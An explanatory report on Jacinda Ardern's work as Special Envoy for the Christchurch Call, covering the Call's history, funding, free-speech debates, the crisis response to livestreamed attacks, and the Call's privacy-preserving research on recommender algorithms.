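# Jacinda Ardern as Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call, and her views on algorithms and AI

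## What is the Christchurch Call, and what did Ardern do as its Special Envoy?

Jacinda Ardern was prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 until she resigned in January 2023. From April 2023 to June 2024 she worked, unpaid, as the country's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement between governments and technology companies to get terrorist material off the internet. As prime minister, she had co-founded the Call and, in September 2022, launched its research project on algorithms.

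### The attack and the agreement

On 15 March 2019, an Australian gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and injuring dozens more. He broadcast the first 17 minutes live on Facebook. HSToday reported that the broadcast began while he was still driving to the first mosque.

Facebook's live broadcast of the attack had fewer than 200 views, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) by Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice president. The original video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it. No viewer reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video spread mainly through copies. Before Facebook knew of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Other people then uploaded it repeatedly, some to promote the killer and some to denounce him. Facebook's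 *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reported that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 or so were already on the site when Facebook found them. These figures don't include any copies Facebook missed.

Rosen's explanation of the failure is useful because the Call relies on some of the same tools. Facebook's detection software had too few examples of footage like this to learn from. A more sensitive filter might have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams, and reviewers could then have missed the real emergency. Once the company had the original video, it could compute a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) and block anything that matched. But people filmed the video off their screens, re-cut it and re-recorded it, and Facebook blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. It identified some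 of these by matching the soundtrack instead.

Two months later, on 15 May 2019, Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. It aims to eliminate "terrorist and violent extremist content" online. The text never defines this phrase, but it covers footage of attacks and attackers' manifestos. *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists the first supporters as eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission. The United States declined to join, a decision that DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* criticised at the time. It joined later under President Biden. By May 2024, the Call's community had grown to 56 governments, 19 companies, 13 partner bodies and over 50 civil society groups, according to the *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon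 And Emmanuel Macron*, which Macron issued with New Zealand's new prime minister. An arrangement like this, in which governments, companies and civil society groups negotiate and act together, is usually called multistakeholder.

The Christchurch Call contains 25 commitments: five by governments, seven by companies and 13 by both together. Governments promise to enforce their laws against terrorist content, work on the causes of extremism and encourage news media not to amplify attacks. Companies promise to prevent uploads of such content, remove what gets through, publish figures on what they take down and let users appeal. Most of this is content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions about which user posts to remove, restrict or leave up. The joint commitments include sharing databases of hashes with smaller platforms and agreeing on a procedure for the hours after an attack.

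In one commitment that goes beyond moderation, companies promised to review algorithms that "may drive users towards and/or amplify" terrorist content, and to change them where that happens. These are mainly recommender systems, which choose and order what each user of a platform sees. Under the commitment, any reporting on these reviews should not compromise trade secrets.

The Call's commitments are voluntary, and governments and companies face no penalty under it for breaking them. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network, made up of more than 50 civil society organisations and individuals, surveyed signatories about their compliance and wrote evaluation reports. The Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) says that senior staff in governments and companies objected, that the network heard some countries would refuse to deal with it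 if it published the reports, and that a majority of its members voted against doing so. The project, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, left the network on 9 November 2023, a day before the Call's leaders met in Paris. Its founder, Milton Mueller, later complained that India was not honouring its commitments, according to Newshub's *Chris Hipkins calls for Christopher Luxon's Government to show leadership* (2024).

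This is one side's account, from a member that was leaving, though the project also credited New Zealand and France with good faith. If it is accurate, some of the best outside evidence on whether signatories keep their promises was never published, and claims about the Call's results rely heavily on its own supporters.

### A committee of one

Chris Hipkins, who succeeded Ardern as prime minister, created the envoy post for her in March 2023. RNZ's *Former PM Jacinda Ardern appointed as Christchurch Call envoy* (2023) reported him saying that the post would let him concentrate on cyclone recovery and the cost of living, and that her relationships with leaders and technology companies would speed up the Call's work. Ardern started on 17 April.

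The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *The Prime Minister's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call*, a release of the Cabinet paper, appointment letter and terms of reference, sets out the terms of the job. Ardern could act on Hipkins's behalf in dealing with the Call's leaders and could convene meetings. She oversaw the work programme and gave the prime minister independent advice on the Call. Administratively, she was a "Ministerial Advisory Committee of one", with no formal decision-making powers, no responsibility for developing policy and no authority to direct government agencies. Decisions stayed with Hipkins, alongside Macron. The post gave her access and a platform, but she had to persuade governments and companies to act.

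The terms of reference Hipkins gave Ardern also put "a particular focus" on the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, the Call's project to study how users and recommender systems affect each other.

Ardern could give a personal view in public at any time, but she had to label it as personal and could not imply that it was the view of the prime minister or of the Call's members. When she spoke as envoy, she did so in consultation with the prime minister and the department. Unlabelled statements in her speeches and articles from these months are therefore partly New Zealand government positions, and her silence on a subject is weak evidence of what she thought about it.

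Cabinet set aside up to NZ$625,000 for the work: NZ$125,000 for the financial year ending in June 2023 and NZ$500,000 for the next. None of it was salary. About half, NZ$322,000, was for policy and administrative support. Another NZ$110,000 was for communications and events, and NZ$62,000 was for travel by Ardern and her support staff. The rest covered technology, security, overheads and a contingency.

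The money became a political issue. ACT, a small right-wing party that joined the governing coalition in late 2023, claimed in *Taxpayers off the hook for Ardern's pet project* (2024) that Hipkins had agreed to pay Ardern NZ$450,000 to NZ$500,000 a year for her expenses. ACT was wrong about who got the money. The larger figure matches one year's ceiling for the whole support operation. In reply to an information request, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2024) said it had spent NZ$17,236 on Ardern's travel and accommodation between April 2023 and late January 2024, and that she had claimed no reimbursements.

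ACT's criticism was more justified for the Call as a whole. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2024) gave its total travel costs for the Call as NZ$6,229 in 2021/22, NZ$124,835 in 2022/23 and NZ$253,818 in 2023/24 up to 10 June. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2023) reported spending a further NZ$638,646 in 2022/23, more than double the previous year's amount, and attributed the rise to hosting a summit and rebuilding the Call's website. But the summit took place in September 2022, when Ardern was still prime minister, so much of the increase was unrelated to the envoy post.

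New Zealand's freedom-of-information law covered Ardern's post, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2024) released a dated list of her engagements up to December 2023. Twelve of the 49 entries fall on 9 and 10 November, around the Call's summit in Paris, where she also met Macron. Many of the rest are panels, keynotes and recorded video addresses. She met Microsoft and OpenAI twice each. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call in 2023.

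The list shows no meetings with Meta or Google. Neither company attended the November summit, according to The Spinoff's *What's going on with Jacinda Ardern and the Christchurch Call?* (2024), and Macron said this showed that they "don't want to play anymore". Officials may well have kept in contact with both, and the list leaves out Ardern's unplanned conversations with her own support unit. Still, Hipkins had justified the appointment partly by her relationships with technology companies, and Meta and Google own Facebook and YouTube, where the footage spread in 2019. This evidence suggests she had better access to the newer AI companies than to the platforms the Call was written for.

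Ardern also spent a lot of time with philanthropies, according to the list. On 8 June 2023 alone, she met the Obama Foundation, Schmidt Futures and a group that included the Hewlett, Packard and Skoll foundations. The department did not record what they discussed, but the Cabinet paper had named long-term support for the Call as one purpose of her appointment, and within a year the Call needed donors.

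### The Harvard fellowships

Harvard University gave Ardern three fellowships that overlapped with her time as envoy. The one about technology made her the first Knight Tech Governance Leadership Fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, from August 2023 to August 2024. The other two, the Angelopoulos Global Public Leaders Fellowship and a place as a Hauser Leader, were about leadership and were based at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. Both programs bring prominent people to campus to talk with students and staff.

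The Kennedy School announced that, as Knight Fellow, Ardern would study ways to improve content standards and platform accountability for extremist content, and would examine AI governance and algorithmic harms. The Berkman Klein Center linked this work to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Ardern described the fellowship more modestly, saying it would let her work with the centre's staff "as we advance the work of the Christchurch Call".

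The documented results of the fellowship fit her description of it better than the university's. The department lists a panel at the centre's 25th-anniversary reunion in September 2023 and four meetings between Ardern, New Zealand officials and the centre from August to November. She returned in April 2025 for a public conversation with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Harvard Law School's account of that event covers the pandemic, public trust and letters from children, but doesn't mention algorithms or AI. Neither Harvard's announcements and event report nor the New Zealand records list a paper, report or dataset from the fellowship. She held it while serving as envoy, so it most likely gave the Call a link to academic researchers and gave Ardern a base in the United States. Her later statements about AI are therefore best read as a politician's judgments, informed by experts she had met,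 rather than as research findings.

### From government office to foundation

Labour, the party of Ardern and Hipkins, lost the October 2023 election. The incoming parties had criticised the Call. ACT's leader, David Seymour, had accused Ardern in 2022 of "ineffectually grandstanding", and a former leader of Luxon's National Party had dismissed the project in 2019 as a "talkfest". Many people expected the envoy post to end with the change of government.

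It lasted about another seven months. Ardern spoke to Luxon on 7 November, before he took office, and met him on 22 December. Early in 2024 he announced that he had asked her to stay on, and told reporters there had been "some good work done with respect to algorithms with tech companies", according to an Australian Associated Press report in the Maitland Mercury. Meanwhile, Cabinet was deciding what to do with the Call in the long term. By April it had made some decisions in principle, which Luxon's office refused to release.

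On 14 May 2024, Luxon and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Foundation, a non-governmental organisation based in Wellington that would take over the Call's secretariat on 1 July. New Zealand's public funding and Ardern's term as envoy would both end on 30 June.

People gave different reasons for this. Ardern wrote on Instagram that the secretariat had to leave the prime minister's department for the Call to be "a truly multi stakeholder body", as quoted in RNZ's *Christchurch Call to continue as charity* (2024). She also said she had advised Luxon to change her role. Luxon called donor funding the natural next step, in Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024). ACT welcomed a decision to "defund" the Call.

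The dates partly support both explanations. The Call's leaders endorsed a "resilient Secretariat" at the Paris summit on 10 November 2023, before Luxon took office, so his coalition did not invent the restructuring to get rid of Ardern. But a resilient secretariat could still have received some New Zealand funding. The new government chose to end its contribution entirely while it was looking for savings across the public sector. This was easy to do because the 2023 Cabinet paper had budgeted nothing for the envoy's support beyond June 2024.

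Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, argued that the change was good for the Call. She wrote that New Zealand's taxpayers could not remain the only people with money at stake, and that companies that pay for a process have more reason to take it seriously. She compared the Call to ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and also began under government before becoming independent. She expected Meta and Microsoft to be among the funders.

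One worry is that companies will be paying for the body that is supposed to hold them to their promises. Wolbers, who used to work for the Oversight Board that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had given that board over $280 million and carried out 71% of its recommendations, which could be used to argue for or against company funding. But the board publishes its criticisms, whereas the Call's advisory network had voted only months earlier not to publish its own, under pressure from signatories, and donors have at least as much leverage as signatories. The Foundation was also slow to name its backers. Lynch (2024), in *Questions loom over Christchurch Call's future as new foundation launches*, found that the Call's website that June mentioned pledges from "members of the Call Community and philanthropic donors" without saying who they were.

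The Christchurch Call Foundation took in NZ$3.72 million in the year to March 2025 and spent NZ$2.25 million, according to its entry on New Zealand's Charities Register. These first accounts suggest that a shortage of money was not the immediate problem, although some commentators doubted that the Call would survive without taxpayer funding.

Ardern became Patron of the Call, again without pay. Under the joint statement, her task is to keep up dialogue with leaders and raise the Call's profile. She no longer represents New Zealand, and the envoy's rule about labelling personal views ended with that post. Pearse reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that when Ardern announced the change, she measured the Call's success by a response procedure for terrorist attacks that it had helped set up, which had been activated more than 300 times in over 40 countries. That number doesn't show how much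 content the procedure stopped.

Her other current posts include a professorship of practice at the University of Sydney from October 2026. Xinhua's *Former New Zealand PM Ardern joins University of Sydney* (2026) describes the post as centred on leadership and civic trust. According to the Council on Foundations' *Right Honourable Dame Jacinda Ardern*, she is also a fellow at Oxford and a trustee of the Earthshot Prize, leads a programme called Field, and has a role at LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for AI that is safe by design.

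## What does Ardern think social media companies should be responsible for?

Ardern thinks social media companies should be responsible for what their users post, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. She has held this view since the week of the attack. In *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's House Statement on Christchurch mosques terror attack* (2019), delivered to parliament four days after the shootings, she said of the platforms: "They are the publisher. Not just the postman." She said there could not be "a case of all profit no responsibility", but admitted that she did not yet have all the answers.

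She made the same comparison seven years later, at the Sydney Opera House on 8 March 2026. *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm* (McNamara, 2026) quotes her as saying that "we need to start treating social media companies as publishers, not posters". She probably said "posties", New Zealand English for postal workers, which would match the 2019 line. This is a guess, because Refinery29's *Jacinda Ardern Thinks Politics Needs More Empathy*, another report of the talk, omits the remark. She complained that people who post on social media face standards and limits that don't apply to the companies.

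Ardern told a Dublin conference in November 2023 that social media is "a little bit like alcohol" because it doesn't create your personality but can bring out the worst in it, The Journal reported in *Jacinda Ardern on death threats, climate change*. Speaking at the Opera House again on 1 November 2026, she also criticised politicians for worsening polarisation and described the Christchurch attack as a turning point in her understanding of how people could use platforms to incite violence, according to EconoTimes' *Ardern Urges Financial Security for Public Trust, The Guardian Reports* (2026).

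### What publisher status would change

If a newspaper prints a defamatory letter, the victim can sue the newspaper as well as the writer, because an editor chose to print it, but nobody can sue the postal service for delivering the same letter. Declaring platforms to be publishers would mean treating them like the newspaper instead of the postal service. *Online interference* (Harvey, 2025) describes a proposal by Gavin Ellis, a former editor of the *New Zealand Herald*, to give platforms the same responsibilities and liabilities as newspapers and broadcasters.

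US law takes the opposite approach. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 case in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. That ruling made it safer for companies not to moderate, so Section 230 protects platforms whether they moderate or not. New Zealand law is in between. Its Harmful Digital Communications Act of 2015 shields a platform that follows a set procedure when someone complains about a post.

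Treating social media companies as publishers would do less about the Christchurch video than Ardern's slogan suggests, because publishers are only liable for material that is illegal to publish. In New Zealand, the chief censor, David Shanks, ruled the video "objectionable", which made it a crime to possess or distribute it, according to GISWatch's *New Zealand*. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most footage of real violence. Without Section 230, Facebook would face many more defamation suits there, but probably no penalty for showing a massacre.

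Ardern doesn't seem to have specified what liability she wants social media companies to have, and her requests to them have been milder. In a speech in Paris in May 2019, she asked them to act immediately when someone flags terrorist content, make the consequences of sharing it clear to customers, and report their progress in a "verifiable and measurable way". The text is on Scoop, a New Zealand site that republishes speeches and press releases. At Harvard in May 2022, she asked companies to uphold their own terms of service. RNZ's *Govt must step up to police social media* (2022) reported that request alongside a call from the head of InternetNZ, which manages the country's .nz domain names, for the government to do the policing itself. After Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, she said that social media platforms "have a huge responsibility", while admitting that the Call was in "unknown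 territory", as The Spinoff's *'Unknown territory'* (2022) reported.

Ardern's government passed one binding law in this area, a 2021 amendment to New Zealand's classification law that lets officials order a platform to take down objectionable material and sets fines for refusing. The duty begins when the platform receives the order, whereas a newspaper is responsible for what it prints as soon as it prints it.

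Bargaining power may be one reason for the gap between the slogan and the requests. Ardern said in Dublin that Facebook asked to meet her in the first week after the attack, but she held off until she had a list of demands, because "for a brief moment" she had more power than the company and knew this advantage would fade. She could get a voluntary agreement in two months, while publisher liability would have needed legislation in many countries, above all in the United States. According to Straight Arrow News, the United States at first declined to join even the voluntary agreement, on free-expression grounds.

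### The objection from over-removal

The usual argument against publisher liability is that it would lead companies to delete lawful speech. Leaving up an illegal post risks a lawsuit or a fine, while deleting a legal one usually does little more than annoy one user, so a company will delete posts it is unsure about. Newspapers can work under the same rule because editors read everything before it is printed. No large platform can do that, so its software has to make most of the decisions, and in 2019 Facebook's software could not reliably distinguish footage of a massacre from footage of a video game.

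*New Zealand P.M. Jacinda Ardern Peddles Government Censorship to an International Audience* (Tuccille, 2022), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes Jacob Mchangama, then head of the Danish think tank Justitia, predicting that the European Union's Digital Services Act would lead companies to delete "massive amounts of perfectly legal content". That law generally leaves platforms immune until they know about an illegal post. Full publisher liability would remove this protection, so it should lead companies to delete even more legal content.

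Ardern has responded to the general worry about free speech but has barely addressed this version of it. In *How To Stop The Next Christchurch Massacre*, an opinion article from before the Paris meeting, she wrote that efforts to prevent harm must leave free speech intact, but that nobody has a right "to broadcast mass murder". In Paris she said that protecting fundamental freedoms "underpins" the Call.

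Few people would defend a right to broadcast a murder, so the objection concerns content that is harder to judge, such as news reports that use a clip, researchers' archives, activists' videos documenting atrocities, and angry but legal political posts. Ardern's best available answer is the companies' promise in the Call to let users appeal, though an appeal comes after the removal and helps only the users who make one.

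### The 2022 speech on disinformation

The free-speech criticism grew much louder after Ardern addressed the UN General Assembly in September 2022, while still prime minister. Scoop's *PM Speech* (2022) has the full text, most of which concerns the pandemic, climate change, nuclear weapons and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a war she said was "based on a lie". She then described cyber-attacks and "prolific disinformation" as new weapons of war. She said a lie doesn't kill as a bullet does, but repeated across many platforms it might lead people to take up arms or ignore atrocities. She argued that countries had made international rules for the old weapons without seeing those rules as a threat to liberty, and that "the same must apply now".

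In *New Zealand Prime Minister Calls for a Global Censorship System* (2022), the American law professor Jonathan Turley took this as a plan for worldwide state censorship. He argued that "hateful" and "dangerous" have no fixed meaning, that governments have long used such terms against their critics, and that the way to deal with people who doubt climate change is to persuade them. Tuccille likewise thought Ardern had mentioned free speech only to dismiss it.

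Both critics misdescribed parts of the speech. Turley wrote that Ardern had called a global censorship coalition a "light-touch" approach. She used the phrase when she conceded that leaders worry even light-touch measures could look hostile to free speech. Tuccille quoted her as valuing the right to protest and then saying "that does not mean the absence of transparency, expectations, or even rules", but he cut the lines in between about protecting "a free, secure and open internet". She never proposed removing disinformation, and said she could not yet give the answer to what should be done about it. Her concrete suggestions were to research how automated systems shape what people see online and for more countries to look at the Call.

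The critics had a stronger case about where her argument leads. Terrorist footage is a narrow category, and she presented it as a place to "start". Her other examples included disbelief in climate change, which is lawful in any democracy. If a lie can be a weapon, and weapons need international rules, someone has to decide which statements are lies, and Ardern did not say who. Her main example shows the danger. Six months before she spoke, Russia had made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army, and used the law to jail people who told the truth about Ukraine.

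Durban Local's *Jacinda Ardern's 2022 UN speech sparks debate on free speech and censorship* (2023) noted that a video of the speech was circulating again a year later, when Ardern was the Call's envoy. Turley's *Harvard's Jacinda Ardean Calls on the United Nations to Crack Down* (2023) presented the speech as her "latest attack on free speech" and claimed that her solution was to silence people with opposing views. Some of the hostility she met as envoy was therefore a response to a speech she had given as prime minister, which went well beyond the Call's subject.

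### Who decides what is extremist?

The Call itself has a similar problem, even leaving disinformation aside. In April 2019, before there was a text, ACT's David Seymour objected to a "vague demand" that companies remove content, according to Scoop's *Vague demand for social media clampdown concerning*. The text partly addressed this complaint by listing commitments, but it did not define "violent extremist content". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, praised Ardern's compassion after the attack but included the phrase "pseudo-counter-terrorism at the cost of human rights?" in the headline of its *Christchurch call* (2019).

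The word "terrorist" has some basis in law, since many countries keep lists of banned groups. "Violent extremist" has much less, and this matters more as the companies' joint work expands. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade reported that in September 2019 the technology companies announced that their joint counter-terrorism body would cover violent extremism as well as terrorism. Each government that supports the Call can apply its own definition of an extremist. Tuccille pointed to US federal advisories that treated the Gadsden flag, a banner from the American Revolution, as a possible sign of violent extremism, and many governments are more repressive than that of the United States.

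The Call's stated aim of "eliminating" this content adds to the pressure. *Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call*, a working paper from Victoria University of Wellington, described the Call as well-intentioned but said that eliminating the content would be impossible without draconian censorship. It added that this was no excuse for doing nothing.

New Zealand's handling of the attack video is a better model than the Call's wording. Shanks, a named official, applied a statute to one publication. He explained that the video went beyond legal hate speech because it promoted murder and terrorism, and he ruled that experts, reporters and academics could have access to it. The Call leaves such decisions to companies and governments, each applying their own rules. That is tolerable for a recording of a massacre, which almost everyone can identify, but it gets steadily worse for manifestos,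 slogans and political speech.

### Has the "civil defence" model worked?

Ardern's strongest claim for the Call is about those recordings. She said in Sydney in March 2026 that there is now "a civil defence-style model" for livestreamed attacks, and "that's why you don't see that same kind of thing happening again".

She had unveiled the shared crisis plan at the UN in September 2019, saying that New Zealand had been "left scrambling" after the attack. Much of the work falls to the companies' body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. In outline, the response goes like this:

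1. A company or government spots an attack that someone is broadcasting or has filmed for an audience, and alerts the others.
2. The Forum checks whether the footage is real and spreading on its members' services. If so, it declares an incident.
3. Companies that have the footage add its hashes to a shared database.
4. The other members check uploads against those hashes, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.
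5. Companies and governments keep exchanging information, including about new versions, until the spread slows.

This sequence begins once footage exists, so it can't stop an attacker from going live. It is mainly useful against copies, which were the right target in 2019. Few people watched the Christchurch broadcast live, but users uploaded copies to YouTube as often as once a second for a day, according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*. McNamara reports that Ardern said about 1.5 million copies were removed over the following year. Facebook alone removed that many in the first 24 hours, so her account understates how fast the video spread.

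Two later attacks, both broadcast on the streaming site Twitch, give a rough test of the plan. In October 2019, weeks after Ardern unveiled it, a gunman killed two people in Halle, Germany, after failing to get into a synagogue. Twitch said about five people watched live and some 2,200 saw the recording in the half hour before the company removed it. In May 2022 a gunman who had cited the Christchurch killer as an inspiration murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch said it cut that broadcast less than two minutes after the shooting began. This was a large improvement on Christchurch, where the broadcast had ended before anyone reported it to Facebook.

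Someone recorded the Buffalo stream before Twitch cut it, and one copy on the video site Streamable drew more than three million views before the site removed it. The original Christchurch video had about 4,000 views on Facebook. These figures don't measure total spread, since nobody knows how many people watched copies of the Christchurch video across the internet. But even when a platform cuts a broadcast in two minutes, a copy can still reach an audience of millions if one site is slow to remove it.

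It is also hard to say how much the Call contributed to the faster removal. Twitch cut the Buffalo stream on its own, before sharing hashes could have helped. Facebook tightened its rules on who could broadcast live just before the Paris meeting, probably with the meeting in mind, which would partly support Ardern's claim. Companies had also been sharing hashes of terrorist material since before the Christchurch attack. The Call very likely made this cooperation faster and brought governments into it, but Ardern gives it sole credit when she says "that's why".

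Such broadcasts have not stopped. During the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, four years after Ardern unveiled the crisis plan, Hamas gunmen used victims' phones and Facebook accounts to broadcast families they were holding hostage.

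## What does Ardern say about recommender algorithms, and what has the Call's research on them shown?

Ardern says that recommender systems determine much of what people see online and that, at worst, they can help radicalise someone. When speaking more carefully, she has said that outsiders don't have the data to know whether this happens. The Call's research has shown that outsiders can study a platform's data without seeing it, but the results so far concern job adverts and racy videos rather than extremism.

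### How a recommender system ranks posts

A recommender system first retrieves a set of candidate posts from everything on the platform, then ranks them for one user. Both steps depend on what that user did before, as Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, explain. In a typical design, the software estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, and adds them up:

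score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights strongly affect which posts a user sees first. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores about 0.12. An inflammatory political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.29, so the user sees it first. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for engagement, session length and return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers.

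A system like this could promote extremism without anyone intending it. Each click changes the next prediction, so someone who watches a video about immigration is shown more of them. If other people who watched those videos went on to white-nationalist ones, the software may suggest those too. This is the "rabbit hole" theory. The rival explanation is that people with extreme views look for extreme material, and the software gives them what they want. A list of what someone watched is consistent with both explanations, so researchers need to know what the platform offered and what the user would have watched without its recommendations.

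### What Ardern claims

Ardern saw part of the Christchurch video on the day of the attack. She first disclosed this in an opinion article before the Paris meeting, writing that she "inadvertently saw it", according to the NZ Herald's *PM reveals she saw the Christchurch mosque shootings video* (2019). In a later documentary, she said she had opened a social media platform and the video began playing in her feed. "It found me," she said, according to Newshub's *Patrick Gower* (2021). She told the story again after leaving office, and GZERO Media reported that the experience drives her work for the Call.

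She probably saw a copy of the video, although GZERO Media called it a livestream. Few people watched the broadcast live, and by this account she already knew about the attack when she picked up her phone to share the news. A copy can appear in a user's feed simply because an account they follow has shared it. Her experience is good evidence that a platform can show a massacre to someone who never asked to see it, but much weaker evidence about radicalisation, since she was horrified and closed the video at once.

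Ardern's fullest public statement on algorithms is her commencement address at Harvard in May 2022. Harvard Magazine published the prepared text as Ardern (2022), *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern Commencement Address*. In it, she said that algorithms serve people what they seek, "sometimes before we even know we're looking". She said that at best this personalises the user's experience, and at worst the experience "can be radicalised". She asked companies to start by being transparent about how their algorithms work and what outcomes they deliver. She also called social media a tool that is neither good nor bad, and declined to say whether algorithms or older faults in the media were to blame for disinformation.

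In the same speech, she said New Zealand's royal commission had found that the gunman "was radicalised online". *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, says only that online content radicalised him "in part". "Online" covers forums, private groups and videos he searched for, as well as content that algorithms recommended. The gunman told the commission that YouTube had been a more important source for him than far-right sites. Ardern said in December 2020 that she would raise this with YouTube's leaders. But this is only his own account, and it doesn't show whether YouTube recommended the videos or he searched for them.

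Ardern was more cautious four months after her Harvard speech, in a Cabinet paper released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022). She wrote that there were still questions about "whether" algorithms contribute to radicalisation and the spread of extremist content, and blamed a "dearth of independent research". That November, The Spinoff quoted her saying "we need more research" into how companies curate people's online experiences.

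At the Paris Peace Forum in 2025, Ardern said AI could either help disrupt radicalisation or increase it, and pointed to the Call's algorithmic research. GZERO Media (2025), in its own words rather than hers, described that research as aimed at "pathways to radicalization". Her position over these years is best described as a strong suspicion. She says algorithms can radicalise, but when she had to justify spending public money, she said nobody had yet established whether they do.

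### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

Companies promised in 2019 to review their algorithms. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that several speakers at the Call's September 2022 summit complained of a "lack of traction" on those commitments. They said outsiders couldn't audit the algorithms because they couldn't get the data.

Platforms have some good reasons to withhold it. Their logs contain people's private behaviour, and their ranking methods are trade secrets. Researchers who got access often had to go through long legal negotiations or work inside a secure building. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, concluded in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that only the companies could use the best methods for measuring these systems' effects.

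Ardern announced the Initiative at the same summit, in New York. The plan was to spend about US$1.5 million over roughly nine months on software that would let outsiders study platform data safely. Hearn (2022), in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*, reposted the launch statement, which together with the Cabinet paper and the partners' own announcements gives the following roles:

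- New Zealand contributed NZ$917,000 and linked the project to the Call's other members.
- Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined, and looked for a second platform to test. It owns LinkedIn, which later took part.
- The United States was a joint funder, according to the Cabinet paper, though the launch statement gave no amount.
- Twitter's machine-learning ethics team was to provide the first real test.
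- OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source privacy software, built the system.

New Zealand's share was worth roughly US$550,000 at the time, so it and Microsoft covered about two-thirds of the planned cost. Meta, Google and TikTok were missing from the announcement. Rawhiti-Connell put the three companies' combined annual revenue at $400 billion in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*.

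### How a researcher can study data without seeing it

OpenMined's software is called PySyft. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* and the case study describe roughly this procedure:

1. The company loads its data onto a server that it controls. The raw data never leaves.
2. The researcher downloads mock data, which has the same structure but fake contents, and uses it to write and test code.
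3. The researcher sends the company the code and the question it is meant to answer.
4. The company approves or refuses the request.
5. If the company approves, the server runs the code on the real data and releases only the answer.

Even the answer to a query can reveal private information. If a researcher counts the users who watched a certain video, then counts them again without one particular person, the difference reveals whether that person watched it. The project therefore used differential privacy, which adds a small random error to each answer. Formally, a method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, any given set of answers is at most e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more error. Each query uses up some of a total ε, called the privacy budget, and when it runs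 out the researcher can't run any more queries.

For example, suppose a video site's log holds a million recommendations, one per user, and a researcher wants to know whether the site favours suggestive videos, which make up 5% of the catalogue. The code counts 51,204 recommendations of these videos. With ε set at 0.1, a standard method adds random noise that averages about 10 in either direction, so the researcher might receive the figure 51,196, without seeing any user's record. That is 5.1% of recommendations, close to the videos' share of the catalogue, so the site isn't favouring them by much.

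The main weakness is the fourth step, because a company with something to hide could refuse the question. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that companies could approve or refuse every question in OpenMined's deployments so far, and they suggest laws to require cooperation with important research. They also note that the software doesn't yet stop a company from deleting records before an audit.

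### The two completed tests

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, nearly five months late and a day after the Call's summit in Paris. Four outside researchers had sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

At Dailymotion, the researchers used a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how heavily the site recommended it, to test whether the site's algorithms disproportionately amplified videos that scored high for suggestiveness. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not.

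LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data on public posts, according to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise. Each row was the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. The researchers studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries, and found that it spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

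The tests showed that researchers could use the software to get useful answers from private data, and that the two companies would allow it. But the answers don't help answer Ardern's question. A site that gives most of its recommendations to a few videos could be promoting football highlights or propaganda. LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session, so it couldn't show what happened further down the feed. Logs of what a platform recommended also can't show whether anyone's views changed.

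OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside scrutiny is too strong to rest on tests with two willing companies. According to OpenMined's own case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The tests were also not entirely independent of OpenMined, since two of the technical report's four authors, Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, co-wrote posts on OpenMined's blog.

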